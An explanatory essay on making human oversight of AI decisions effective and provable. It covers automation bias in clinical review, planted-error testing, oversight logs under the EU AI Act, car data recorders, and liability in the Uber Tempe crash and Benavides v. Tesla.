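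Omissions are harder to notice than bad suggestions. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI recommendations were omissions, such as leaving out a crucial test. A reviewer who only checks the items listed will miss these omissions. It seems worth testing a form on which the doctor must answer "What is missing?" before approving the recommendations.

Better evidence supports warnings about particular cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. These doctors scored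 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general score and the lights together, so either might account for most of the improvement.

Explanations are less dependable. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several explanation formats on radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning helped them most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. As with the misleading sources, an explanation helps only if it lets the reviewer recognize a wrong answer.

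### Judging before seeing the answer

Htin suggests that a judge should have to write down reasons for a sentence before seeing the software's risk score, and then reconcile the two if they differ. This should stop the score from shaping the judge's first impression.

The evidence that doctors are more accurate when they judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion is weak. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% overall and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw it first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, but they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong.

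The software was part of the problem. When the doctor went first, Everett and colleagues' AI received the doctor's opinion along with the case. It had instructions to analyse the case independently, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Its "second opinion" would often have repeated the doctor's own. The software should therefore produce its answer before it receives the doctor's, and show it only after the doctor has answered.

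Judging first is still useful because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's answer. Without that record, it is very hard to tell whether the reviewer agreed with the machine or deferred to it.

### Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases

If people can't examine everything carefully, they can examine less. The best evidence for this comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each one for risk, and two radiologists read only those with high scores, while one radiologist read the rest.

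In a trial of AI in breast cancer screening, the AI group's radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the ordinary group. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed, were no more common (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). The trial didn't measure deaths, and it doesn't show that the software can work alone, since a radiologist still read every mammogram.

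Selecting cases for human review works only if the system can identify the doubtful ones. Wu and colleagues warn that language models can't do this reliably. Disagreement between models from different companies, as in the traffic-light trial, may be a better sign of doubt than one model's confidence. But all the models can be wrong about the same case, so reviewers should also get some of the cases the system classifies as easy.

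### Reviewing a system that is better than the reviewer

A reviewer improves on an AI system only if the errors they fix outnumber the right answers they spoil:

share of answers wrong × share of those fixed > share of answers right × share of those spoiled

Suppose a reviewer fixes half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer can spoil up to 5.6% of its right answers before the review does more harm than good. At 95% accuracy the limit is 2.6%, and at 99% it is 0.5%. A software update that makes the AI more accurate can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, even if the reviewer does the job as well as before.

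In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians' final answers contained more errors than the AI's. The physicians were right in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right. The comparison is a little unfair, because they were answering questions rather than approving answers. The AI ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the best model, and a better one would have left them fewer errors to fix.

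Sometimes a person can't check an AI system's output at all. Htin gives the example of software that detects tumours from image patterns that no human can see. If a hospital bought the software for that ability, asking a radiologist to confirm each finding by eye makes no sense.

Reviewers should still have a role, because some errors are more harmful than others. One missed stroke may do more harm than dozens of unnecessary scans. A rule could let reviewers order another test or call the patient in whenever they have doubts, but require a second opinion before they cancel a treatment that the system recommends. Most of the mistakes they made would then do little harm.

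Reviewers may also have information the system lacks. For example, a nurse can see that a patient has turned grey since the last blood test. The system may do better than the nurse when both have the same information, but here the nurse has more.

A reviewer can't tell from single cases that a system does badly overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before outsiders tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alarms were false. Doctors saw these alarms one patient at a time, but finding the problem required comparing thousands of predictions with what happened to the patients. Making such comparisons is a better use of an expert than approving alarms.

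Another AI system may eventually check individual cases better than a person can. Wu and colleagues found that models caught 2.6 percentage points more errors when they reviewed another company's model than when they reviewed themselves, though the result depended on having a strong model do the final review. They also think people can't keep reviewing every recommendation as their number grows.

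### What a human can offer besides accuracy

Some reasons for involving a person would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Suppose software assesses disability benefit claims correctly 96% of the time, and officials do so 90% of the time. The software refuses a woman's claim because a hospital letter never reached her file.

The woman can tell an official about the letter, which gives the official information the software didn't have. If the official had only the same file, accuracy would favor leaving the refusal in place. An appeal works by bringing in new facts, so the person who hears it needs the power to change the decision and enough time to listen, but doesn't need to be better than the software at reading files.

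Accountability requires that a woman whose claim was refused, or her representative in parliament, be able to question the person who decided that some wrongful refusals were acceptable. That person may never have seen her claim. Making a junior official sign the decision gives her someone to complain about, but the official can't explain why wrongful refusals were accepted.

Legitimacy is harder to define. Many people would object to losing their income through a process in which nobody considered their situation, even if they knew it was accurate. That objection is reasonable, and a legislature may decide that human consideration is worth some extra errors. But it should say so openly, because Green objects to signatures that give only the appearance of consideration.

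These purposes require different amounts of human work. If an agency handles 100,000 claims a year, spending three minutes approving each one takes 5,000 hours. The agency could instead let the software grant claims without human approval, check a sample of them, and have an official talk to each person whose claim the software flags for refusal before reading the software's reasons. If the software flags one claim in ten, the same 5,000 hours would allow half an hour for each of those people.

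## Keeping proof that human control was real

An inspector needs records that would look different if nobody had been in control. For example, an agency that promises every claimant facing refusal half an hour with an official may have to prove, two years later, that a particular claimant got it. Its policy manual won't help much, because the manual would be the same if the officials had skipped every conversation.

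Many organisations don't have such records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* draws on Sharma's readiness checks at about a dozen organisations. When Sharma asked for proof of human oversight, teams tended to point to an organisational chart. They often couldn't list their AI systems either. They would name three or four, and then someone from human resources would mention a screening tool being piloted. Consultants have a reason to find gaps, but these seem plausible.

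Once an organisation knows which systems it uses, it can build up proof for each of them in six steps.

1. *Name the person.* One named person answers for each kind of decision, with a named deputy for absences.
2. *State their powers.* The job description says that they may override the system, and when they may halt it altogether.
3. *Set a time budget.* The organisation measures how long a proper check takes and caps the number of files per shift.
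4. *Log what they saw and did.* The log records the software version, what was on the screen, when the reviewer opened the file and decided, and a line of reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.
5. *Test them.* The organisation plants known errors and counts how many the reviewers catch.
6. *Act on the results.* It changes the workload, the training or the software, and records the change.

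Most of these steps appear in the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for the EU's own institutions. The checklist adds that staff should be able to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal, and that an organisation should review its oversight whenever it updates the software. It is meant for self-assessment and is not a formal test of compliance.

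The log has to be made at the time of the decision. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible. For the same reason, neither the reviewer nor their manager should be able to edit the log.

Langer and colleagues compare two ways of checking compliance. A checklist is quick, but it confirms only that safeguards such as training and a stop button exist. An experiment can show whether staff catch errors, but it is expensive and its results may not apply to another workplace. One solution they suggest is to add experiments where the checklist gives no clear answer. That seems too lenient for decisions that can seriously hurt people, because a reviewer who misses most errors can still pass the checklist with no unclear answers.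 Planting errors in ordinary work is also much cheaper than running a controlled study.

The sixth step is the easiest to neglect. If an inspector finds three years of poor test results and no change in the workload, the organisation's records are the best evidence against it.

### The engineer's seal

American engineers have long had to prove that they controlled the work they approve. A licensed engineer may put their personal seal only on drawings and other work of which they were in "responsible charge". The Alabama Administrative Code defines this as direct control, personal supervision and legal responsibility. The engineer must also have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design. An engineer who first sees a design when it is finished will struggle to meet that standard, even if they check it well.

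In North Carolina, the engineer must have had the authority to change or reject the work during its development as well as at the end. Until May 2024, an engineer there could be in responsible charge only of an employee's work, according to NC Construction News' *Law*. That rule would have suited AI poorly, since software isn't an employee. The engineer must now prove that they supervised the work.

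Boards test this by asking questions. Under the California Code of Regulations, an engineer who signs documents must be capable of answering questions about them. They don't have to defend each decision as if under cross-examination. They only have to show that they made it and knew enough to make it. For a footbridge designed with the help of AI, the questions might be:

- How large a crowd did you design for, and why?
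- Which alternatives to steel did you consider, and what would they have cost?
- What did you change in the software's first proposal?
- Which assumption would worry you most if it turned out to be wrong?

Someone who only approved the finished work, such as a lawyer who signed off on a lease, will struggle to answer questions about it. NCDOT, North Carolina's transport department, reminds engineers in its training slides that they bear the burden of demonstrating responsible charge. The licensing board therefore doesn't have to prove that an engineer was inattentive.

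The state's licensing board for engineers and surveyors applied the standard to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Engineers must oversee all the data that goes into the AI system. They must also keep records of the inputs, the processing methods, their assessment of the tool, and how they validated the results.

The most demanding requirement is that the engineer must be able to reproduce the output without an AI program. This is reasonable for the load on a beam, which an engineer can calculate by hand or with conventional software. But if an AI system compares 50,000 possible shapes for a roof truss and picks the lightest, no engineer could repeat that search, though they could use conventional software to check that the chosen truss will hold. Read literally, the guideline still requires the engineer to reproduce the result. The board should accept the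 check instead, because the public's safety depends on whether the truss holds, however it was chosen.

Engineers can also limit what their seal covers. If a client asks an engineer to certify something outside their competence or responsible charge, state rules published by Justia require the engineer to narrow the certificate or refuse to sign. In North Carolina, two professionals can certify the same work if each notes under the seal which part is theirs. Other professions could copy this. A radiologist's sign-off might state that they examined the image themselves but relied on the developer's tests for rare diseases. The clinic would then see at once if nobody had checked something. In the earlier X-ray example, the developer and the radiologist never discovered that gap.

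Responsible charge suits projects that last for months and require an engineer to remember a few hundred decisions. A benefits officer who decided 40 claims in one day can't be expected to recall any of them later, so proof of the officer's control has to depend more on records.

### What auditors put on file

Company auditors already keep that kind of record. Their file has to let an experienced auditor understand the basis for the audit report. *AI in audit* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), explains how this works for AI and divides the paperwork between the firm and the team on each audit.

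| Kept centrally by the firm | Kept on the file of each audit |
|---|---|
| What the tool does and when it is suitable | Why the team thought it suitable here |
| How the firm tested it, and when it approved or retired each version | The version used and evidence of its approval |
| Training on how to interpret the output and avoid automation bias | The data or prompts the team entered, and how it knew the data were complete |
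| How the tool's results can be explained | How the team used the output to reach its conclusion |

In one example from the guidance, a tool searches a retailer's accounts for suspicious entries and flags some whose values are unusual for their description and time of posting. The auditors find that the values are correct, so they suspect the similar entries that the tool did *not* flag. These turn out to have the wrong descriptions, although the transactions are genuine. The team then records in the audit file why it concluded that there was no fraud. A file like this is good evidence of human control, because someone who only cleared the tool's list would never have looked at the other entries.

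The FRC followed in March 2026 with guidance on AI that writes text or carries out several steps by itself. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first from any audit regulator. Under the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), firms choose "control points" at which a person reviews the work so far or authorises the next step. In one example, an AI system summarises a company's board minutes, and the auditor still has to read the minutes. This reduces the time saved, but the summary helps the auditor focus on what matters and may include something they would have missed.

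None of this guidance is binding, and the FRC still assesses firms against its existing standards. It also warns that too much documentation takes time away from the audit. If a team checks everything the tool produces against the original sources, it may need to document less about the tool.

### Time budgets and planted errors

Suppose a reviewer at the benefits agency works 480 minutes a day and receives 200 files that the software has already assessed. That leaves 2.4 minutes for each file. The agency times a few careful colleagues and finds that a proper check takes 12 minutes, because they have to read the medical letters and look for anything the software left out. At that pace, the reviewer can check 40 files a day (480 ÷ 12).

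If a proper check takes 12 minutes, 200 checks take 40 hours. Someone who approved 200 files in one working day can't have checked most of them properly, even if the log records them as checked. An inspector can work this out from the staff rota and the number of files, without opening any of them.

The agency then tests how many errors the reviewer catches at the current speed. It plants 50 files with known errors among 2,500 ordinary ones over two and a half weeks, and the reviewer catches 30, a detection rate of 60% (95% confidence interval about 46% to 72%). If the software makes 200 real errors in 10,000 files, about 80 will get past the reviewer, though given the interval the number could be anywhere from about 55 to 108.

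Now suppose the agency cuts the load to 40 files a day and repeats the test with new errors, and the reviewer catches 45 of 50, or 90%. At that rate, about 20 errors would pass instead of 80. Checking 10,000 files would take 250 working days instead of 50, so preventing each extra error would take a little over three days of work. That is probably worth it if an error costs somebody a year's income, but not if it delays a letter by a week.

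Airports have tested staff like this for years. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. A few precautions make the result more reliable:

- Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people find it harder to spot things they seldom see.
- They should include omissions, such as a missing hospital letter, as well as wrong figures.
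- The test should also count how many correct files the reviewer changes. Otherwise someone could score 100% by rejecting everything.
- The agency must remove every planted file before it affects a real claimant.

Fifty planted errors are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to rank staff. Two reviewers who catch 28 and 33 of them may be equally good, and reducing the margin of error to five percentage points either way would take about 370 planted errors. Punishing individuals for their results would also encourage staff to warn each other about the planted files.

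### Why override rates mislead

Many organisations would rather report how often their reviewers overrule the software, since the log already records this. EDPS lists override frequency beside the error detection rate as a possible measure of oversight. But override frequency doesn't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because a low rate could mean that the software makes few errors or that the reviewer isn't paying attention. The following three agencies each process 10,000 files and have an override rate of 2%.

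| | Software errors | Errors caught | Correct files spoiled | Total overrides | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewer | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewer | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| Good software, confused reviewer | 200 | 20 | 180 | 200 | 360 |

In the third agency, the reviewer leaves more errors than the software made. None of this shows in the override rate.

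A high override rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from a diligent reviewer or a nervous one. The EDPS treats a constant need for human correction as a sign that the system isn't fit for use. A legal minimum would make things worse, because reviewers required to overrule 3% of files would do so whether or not the decisions were wrong.

The rate is still useful for comparing reviewers. If ten reviewers get random files from the same pool and one overrules the software a tenth as often as the others, a manager should find out why. The obvious causes to check are those described earlier, such as time pressure or a dislike of writing reasons.

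To find the errors that reviewers missed, the agency has to check accepted files. EDPS suggests auditing a set share of the logs, such as 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. The second checker should decide each case from the original documents, without seeing what the software or the first reviewer concluded. The second check also shows whether the planted errors were realistic. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, 1,000 accepted files should contain about eight. If the second checker finds 25, either the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones or the software makes more errors than the agency thought.

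### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records, from December 2027 for most high-risk systems. High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*; European Commission, *Article 26*). Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 18*).

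These logs mostly record what the machine did. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and those logs must show who verified each match. A lender's log could satisfy the article by recording every credit score, without showing who reviewed a refusal or for how long. A lender that wants to prove it had competent overseers will need its own record of what they did.

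Six months is also short, because a patient may discover a missed tumour two years later, and people in England normally have three years to sue for personal injury. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so a hospital that deletes everything after six months may be breaking the rule even though it meets the minimum. Data protection law favours shorter retention, since the logs contain personal information about patients and staff. A reasonable compromise is to keep the record of each review until the time for a legal challenge has passed, and to delete sooner anything that wouldn't help to reconstruct the review.

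European standards bodies are working on the technical details. In December 2025, an interim guide from Spain's AI regulator still referred to a single planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (AESIA, 2025). Human oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

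The draft's table of contents, also from DIN, is promising. It has sections on reaction time and overloaded overseers, which the AI Act leaves out, and on testing for automation bias. Another section covers cases where nobody could technically intervene in real time, so the drafters don't assume that a stop button always helps. The standard's usefulness will depend on whether the section on automation bias sets a pass mark or only requires a test.

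The part on logging went out for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). A matching international standard had reached its final draft by June (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026), but neither was finished. Once the EU publishes a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard can presume that they comply with the matching parts of the Act. Until then, they can only use the drafts as a guide.

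### What a car records and who can read it

Automated cars can have two kinds of recorder. An *event data recorder* saves data from the seconds around a crash, including the car's speed, its braking and whether the seat belts were fastened. American recorders have typically covered the last five seconds before a crash, and in December 2024 the regulator adopted a rule that extends this to 20 seconds in later models. The recorder shows how the car moved, but it may not show whether a person or the software was driving.

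The second kind, a *data storage system for automated driving*, is meant to answer that question. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, it must record each time the lane-keeping system switches on or off, issues a takeover request, starts an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre, or fails. Each entry has a time and, where relevant, a reason, such as the driver turning the wheel. The memory must hold at least 2,500 entries, which should cover about six months of use. China's own mandatory standard for these recorders has been in force since January 2026.

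For the earlier example of a driver who grabs the wheel 1.5 seconds before a crash, the entries might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 18:04:02 | Takeover request, unplanned event |
| 18:04:09 | System off, driver steering |
| 18:04:10 | Collision detected |

The record shows that the driver was steering at the moment of impact, but not that the software had already misread the lane closure and turned towards the barrier. Investigators would need the camera images and data on what the software detected, which are usually in the manufacturer's logs, some of them on its servers.

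According to industry insiders quoted in 李秀梅's *自动驾驶人机权责首次划定* (2026), Chinese carmakers alone hold the operating data and system logs, and owners, insurers and outside investigators can hardly get access to them. This weakens the manufacturer's burden of proof in China's draft traffic law, because the company that benefits from a finding that the automated driving system was off may also be the only one able to show whether it was. Even an honest company could search more thoroughly for data that clears it than for data that doesn't.

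Evidence can be hard to obtain even when nobody disputes whether the driving system was on. In a Florida lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash, Tesla said it didn't have key data from the car. An expert working for the victims' side later recovered the data from the car's computer, and it turned out that the car had sent Tesla a copy shortly after the crash. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything. Most people contesting a traffic ticket can't afford an expert to recover such data.

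Existing laws give some people better access to the data than others. A US federal law makes the contents of an event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee, but it doesn't cover the logs on a company's servers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain the data their use generates. This right covers the car's owner but not an injured pedestrian, who isn't a user. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires cars with automated driving to store the time and place of each change of control, and the owner must arrange for others to receive this data if they need it for a claim after an accident. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if there was an accident.

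The German rule would be a good model for the activation record, but it doesn't cover the camera images or the software's decisions. A legislature could require the manufacturer to send a sealed copy of both to an independent body within 24 hours of any serious crash. The copy could include only the minute before the impact, so that it revealed little about where the owner had been. If the manufacturer failed to produce the data, the law could presume that the system had been driving.

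## Deciding who pays or is punished

Proof that software was driving, or that a reviewer never opened the file, doesn't determine who must pay for the harm. Suppose a clinic's software drafts a report that misses a lung tumour, a radiologist signs it, and the patient finds out a year later. A court would work through roughly five questions.

1. *Who had a duty to the patient?* The radiologist and the clinic did, because she was their patient. The developer never met her, so a court would need a further reason to hold that it owed her any care.
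2. *Who had the power to prevent the harm?* The radiologist could have looked at the image, the clinic could have allowed more time, and the developer could have tested the software on more tumours of this kind.
3. *What was foreseeable?* If the developer's tests showed that the software misses tumours behind the heart, the developer could foresee the harm. A clinic that never heard about those tests perhaps could not.
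4. *What did the contract shift?* The clinic may have promised to cover the developer's losses. That promise affects which company ends up out of pocket, but the patient never agreed to it and can still sue both.
5. *Who can pay?* Having money doesn't make anyone liable, but it largely determines whom the patient's lawyer sues.

A prosecutor or regulator mostly stops after the third question, since no contract can transfer a prison sentence or a suspended licence.

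American courts often combine the second and third questions in a formula from the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a second reading of difficult images would cost the clinic $30,000 a year and remove a one-in-five yearly chance of missing a tumour, which would cause a loss of $400,000. The expected loss is $80,000 a year, more than the second reading costs, so skipping it is negligent. But the developer might be able to fix the software for all 200 of its clinics for $1 million, or $5,000 each. Under Guido Calabresi's principle of the "cheapest cost avoider", the developer should then be liable. Htin relies on this principle to argue that developers are negligent if they ship systems that users can't reasonably supervise. If no human can see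 the pattern the software relies on, the radiologist's burden of checking it is effectively infinite, so under the formula not checking isn't negligent.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

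Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). A county attorney had cleared Uber of criminal charges in 2019, according to 12News. Herzberg's family reached a settlement with the company.

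The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", and she could have prevented the crash. At 45 mph the car covered about 113 metres in those 5.6 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 60 metres to stop, so she could just about have stopped if she had seen Herzberg three seconds before the impact.

Uber had at least as much power, and used it earlier. According to Streetsblog USA, the company had cut its test crews from two people to one five months before the crash, and had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking because it wasn't compatible with Uber's system. Her lawyer argued that with only one person in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. The authorities said she was streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone. If her lawyers were right, Uber's working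 practices contributed to her distraction.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Uber paid money and Vasquez was left with a criminal record. English law also lets prosecutors charge the company. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company commits a crime if it causes a death through a gross breach of duty and the way its senior managers ran the company was a substantial part of that breach. Uber's decision to reduce the crew and its lack of a safety plan would have been central evidence in such a case, although a jury might still have decided that the failures weren't gross.

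### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled separately with the victims' side.

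In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School. The jury set compensation at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million of this for Benavides's death and $23.1 million for Angulo's injuries. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million.

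The victims' side said the car lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups make the best case against the verdict in their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Braking for hazards outside the lane could also make cars stop for hazards that aren't there and get hit from behind. They say companies will add no safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out three others.

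The argument about the accelerator is good, and may be why the jury put most of the blame on McGee. The argument from industry custom is weaker, because Cadillac had since 2017 sold a car with a driver-monitoring camera and a system that worked only on mapped motorways. Custom isn't always a defence either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though few others in the trade did, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

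The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In a July brief, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Tesla (2025) had argued that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of that share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page still listed the appeal as pending in August.

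| If the appeals court upholds liability and | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the award alone | $200 million | $243 million |
| applies the three-times cap | $128 million | $170 million |
| limits them to Tesla's share of the compensation | $43 million | $85 million |
| removes them | None | $43 million |

Even the lowest total is a lot for one crash. The best argument for punitive damages is that a company that sells hundreds of thousands of cars a year may still find it cheaper to pay $43 million than to redesign them. A Florida Senate bill would have allowed punitive damages against makers of driver-assistance systems only in narrow circumstances, but it died in committee in March 2026.

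### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology rather than the person. A moral crumple zone forms when people hold someone responsible for a failure that person had only limited control over. This can happen without anyone planning it, because news reports and early official statements tend to describe what the operators did in the final minutes, which is the easiest part to see.

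One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water in it, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generators, and managers had tolerated clogged filters for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error.

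The idea fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although Uber had chosen the crew size, the braking design and the level of supervision. Htin adds that people's minds wander during passive monitoring, so her distraction was predictable. But the NTSB found that her phone distracted her throughout the trip, and the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes. Her distraction looks more like a habit than attention fading during a long shift, though months of uneventful driving may have created that habit. She had real control and didn't use it, so any unfairness lay in others escaping punishment.

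Benavides v. Tesla is nearly the reverse of Vasquez's case. McGee owned the car and had his foot on the accelerator, so he had more control than Vasquez did, but the jury still assigned a third of the fault to Tesla. Including punitive damages, Tesla was to pay about 74% of the total award. Whether that is too much depends on whether Tesla's marketing had led McGee to trust Autopilot. The jury could weigh that question because it saw internal evidence from the company. No jury compared Vasquez's conduct with Uber's in this way, because she pleaded guilty.

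### When a professional is negligent for using AI, or for not using it

Few courts have decided what a doctor or lawyer owes a patient or client when AI gets something wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its view in July 2026. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It isn't binding, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies.

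The Taskforce thinks that existing law can handle most of these disputes. Contracts will usually settle who bears the loss within the chain of companies that build and sell AI, and negligence law will cover most of the rest. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an employer can't be liable for an AI system's wrongdoing as it is for an employee's, because the system isn't a legal person, but it can be liable for an employee who misuses AI. Some duties can't be passed on, so an NHS trust may have to compensate a patient for a fault in a bought-in diagnostic tool even if the trust took every reasonable step. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

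A professional has to use reasonable care and skill, a standard the Taskforce calls "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", as quoted in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The court will hear expert evidence on what a competent colleague would have done. Professionals are likely to fall short if they don't investigate a new tool before using it for clients, can't explain roughly how it works, or put confidential information into an insecure system. A court will probably also find them negligent if they don't check the system's output, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*.

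Not using AI can be negligent too. The Taskforce gives the examples of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that could have found a cancer, and a solicitor who doesn't tell a client that an AI tool could help review a very large set of documents. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* records some surprise at this, since professionals would normally use their judgement to choose between suitable tools. The Taskforce answers that AI is a tool like any other. A surgeon who refused to use X-rays would be negligent today but would not have been at some point in the past.

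English courts ask whether a responsible body of the profession would have acted the same way, so a doctor who works without AI is fairly safe while many respected colleagues also work without it. The patient also has to prove that AI would probably have made the difference. Suppose radiologists find 70 of every 100 tumours alone and 80 with the software, and the software never makes them miss one they would have found. The software would then have helped 10 of the 30 patients whose tumours were missed. The chance that it would have helped any one of them is one in three, which is below the "more likely than not" that a court requires. But an expert can run the patient's old scan through the version of the software that was on sale at the time. The Taskforce accepts experiments of this kind as evidence, and one could show almost for certain whether the software would have helped that patient.

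#### Developers further up the chain

The developer of a specialised tool may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model usually will not owe one, because it can't foresee most of the uses that others find for it. This leaves a firm that relies on a large company's model in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle", because both its customers and that company may refuse to accept the risk.

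The Taskforce also suggests that a developer that sends out safety updates may take on a duty of care by doing so, which seems to give developers a reason not to send them. A&O Shearman thinks the risk that they will hold back updates is small, because failing to fix a known fault also makes a lawsuit more likely. It would still be better if a court or legislature ruled out counting an update against the firm that issued it.

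### Chatbots that give unlicensed advice

People with chest pain or an eviction notice often ask a chatbot directly, although the Taskforce assumes there is a professional between the AI and the public. Practising medicine or law without a licence is illegal, but legislators wrote those offences for people who pose as doctors and lawyers, and a chatbot company can argue that it only supplies information.

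New York Senate Bill 7263, as introduced in 2025, would make a chatbot's operator liable for advice that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. People harmed by the advice could sue for their actual losses, and the operator couldn't avoid liability by telling users they were talking to a machine. The bill exempts a developer that only licenses its technology to the operator. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It bars AI products from using titles or wording that imply a health care licence, and the licensing boards enforce it.

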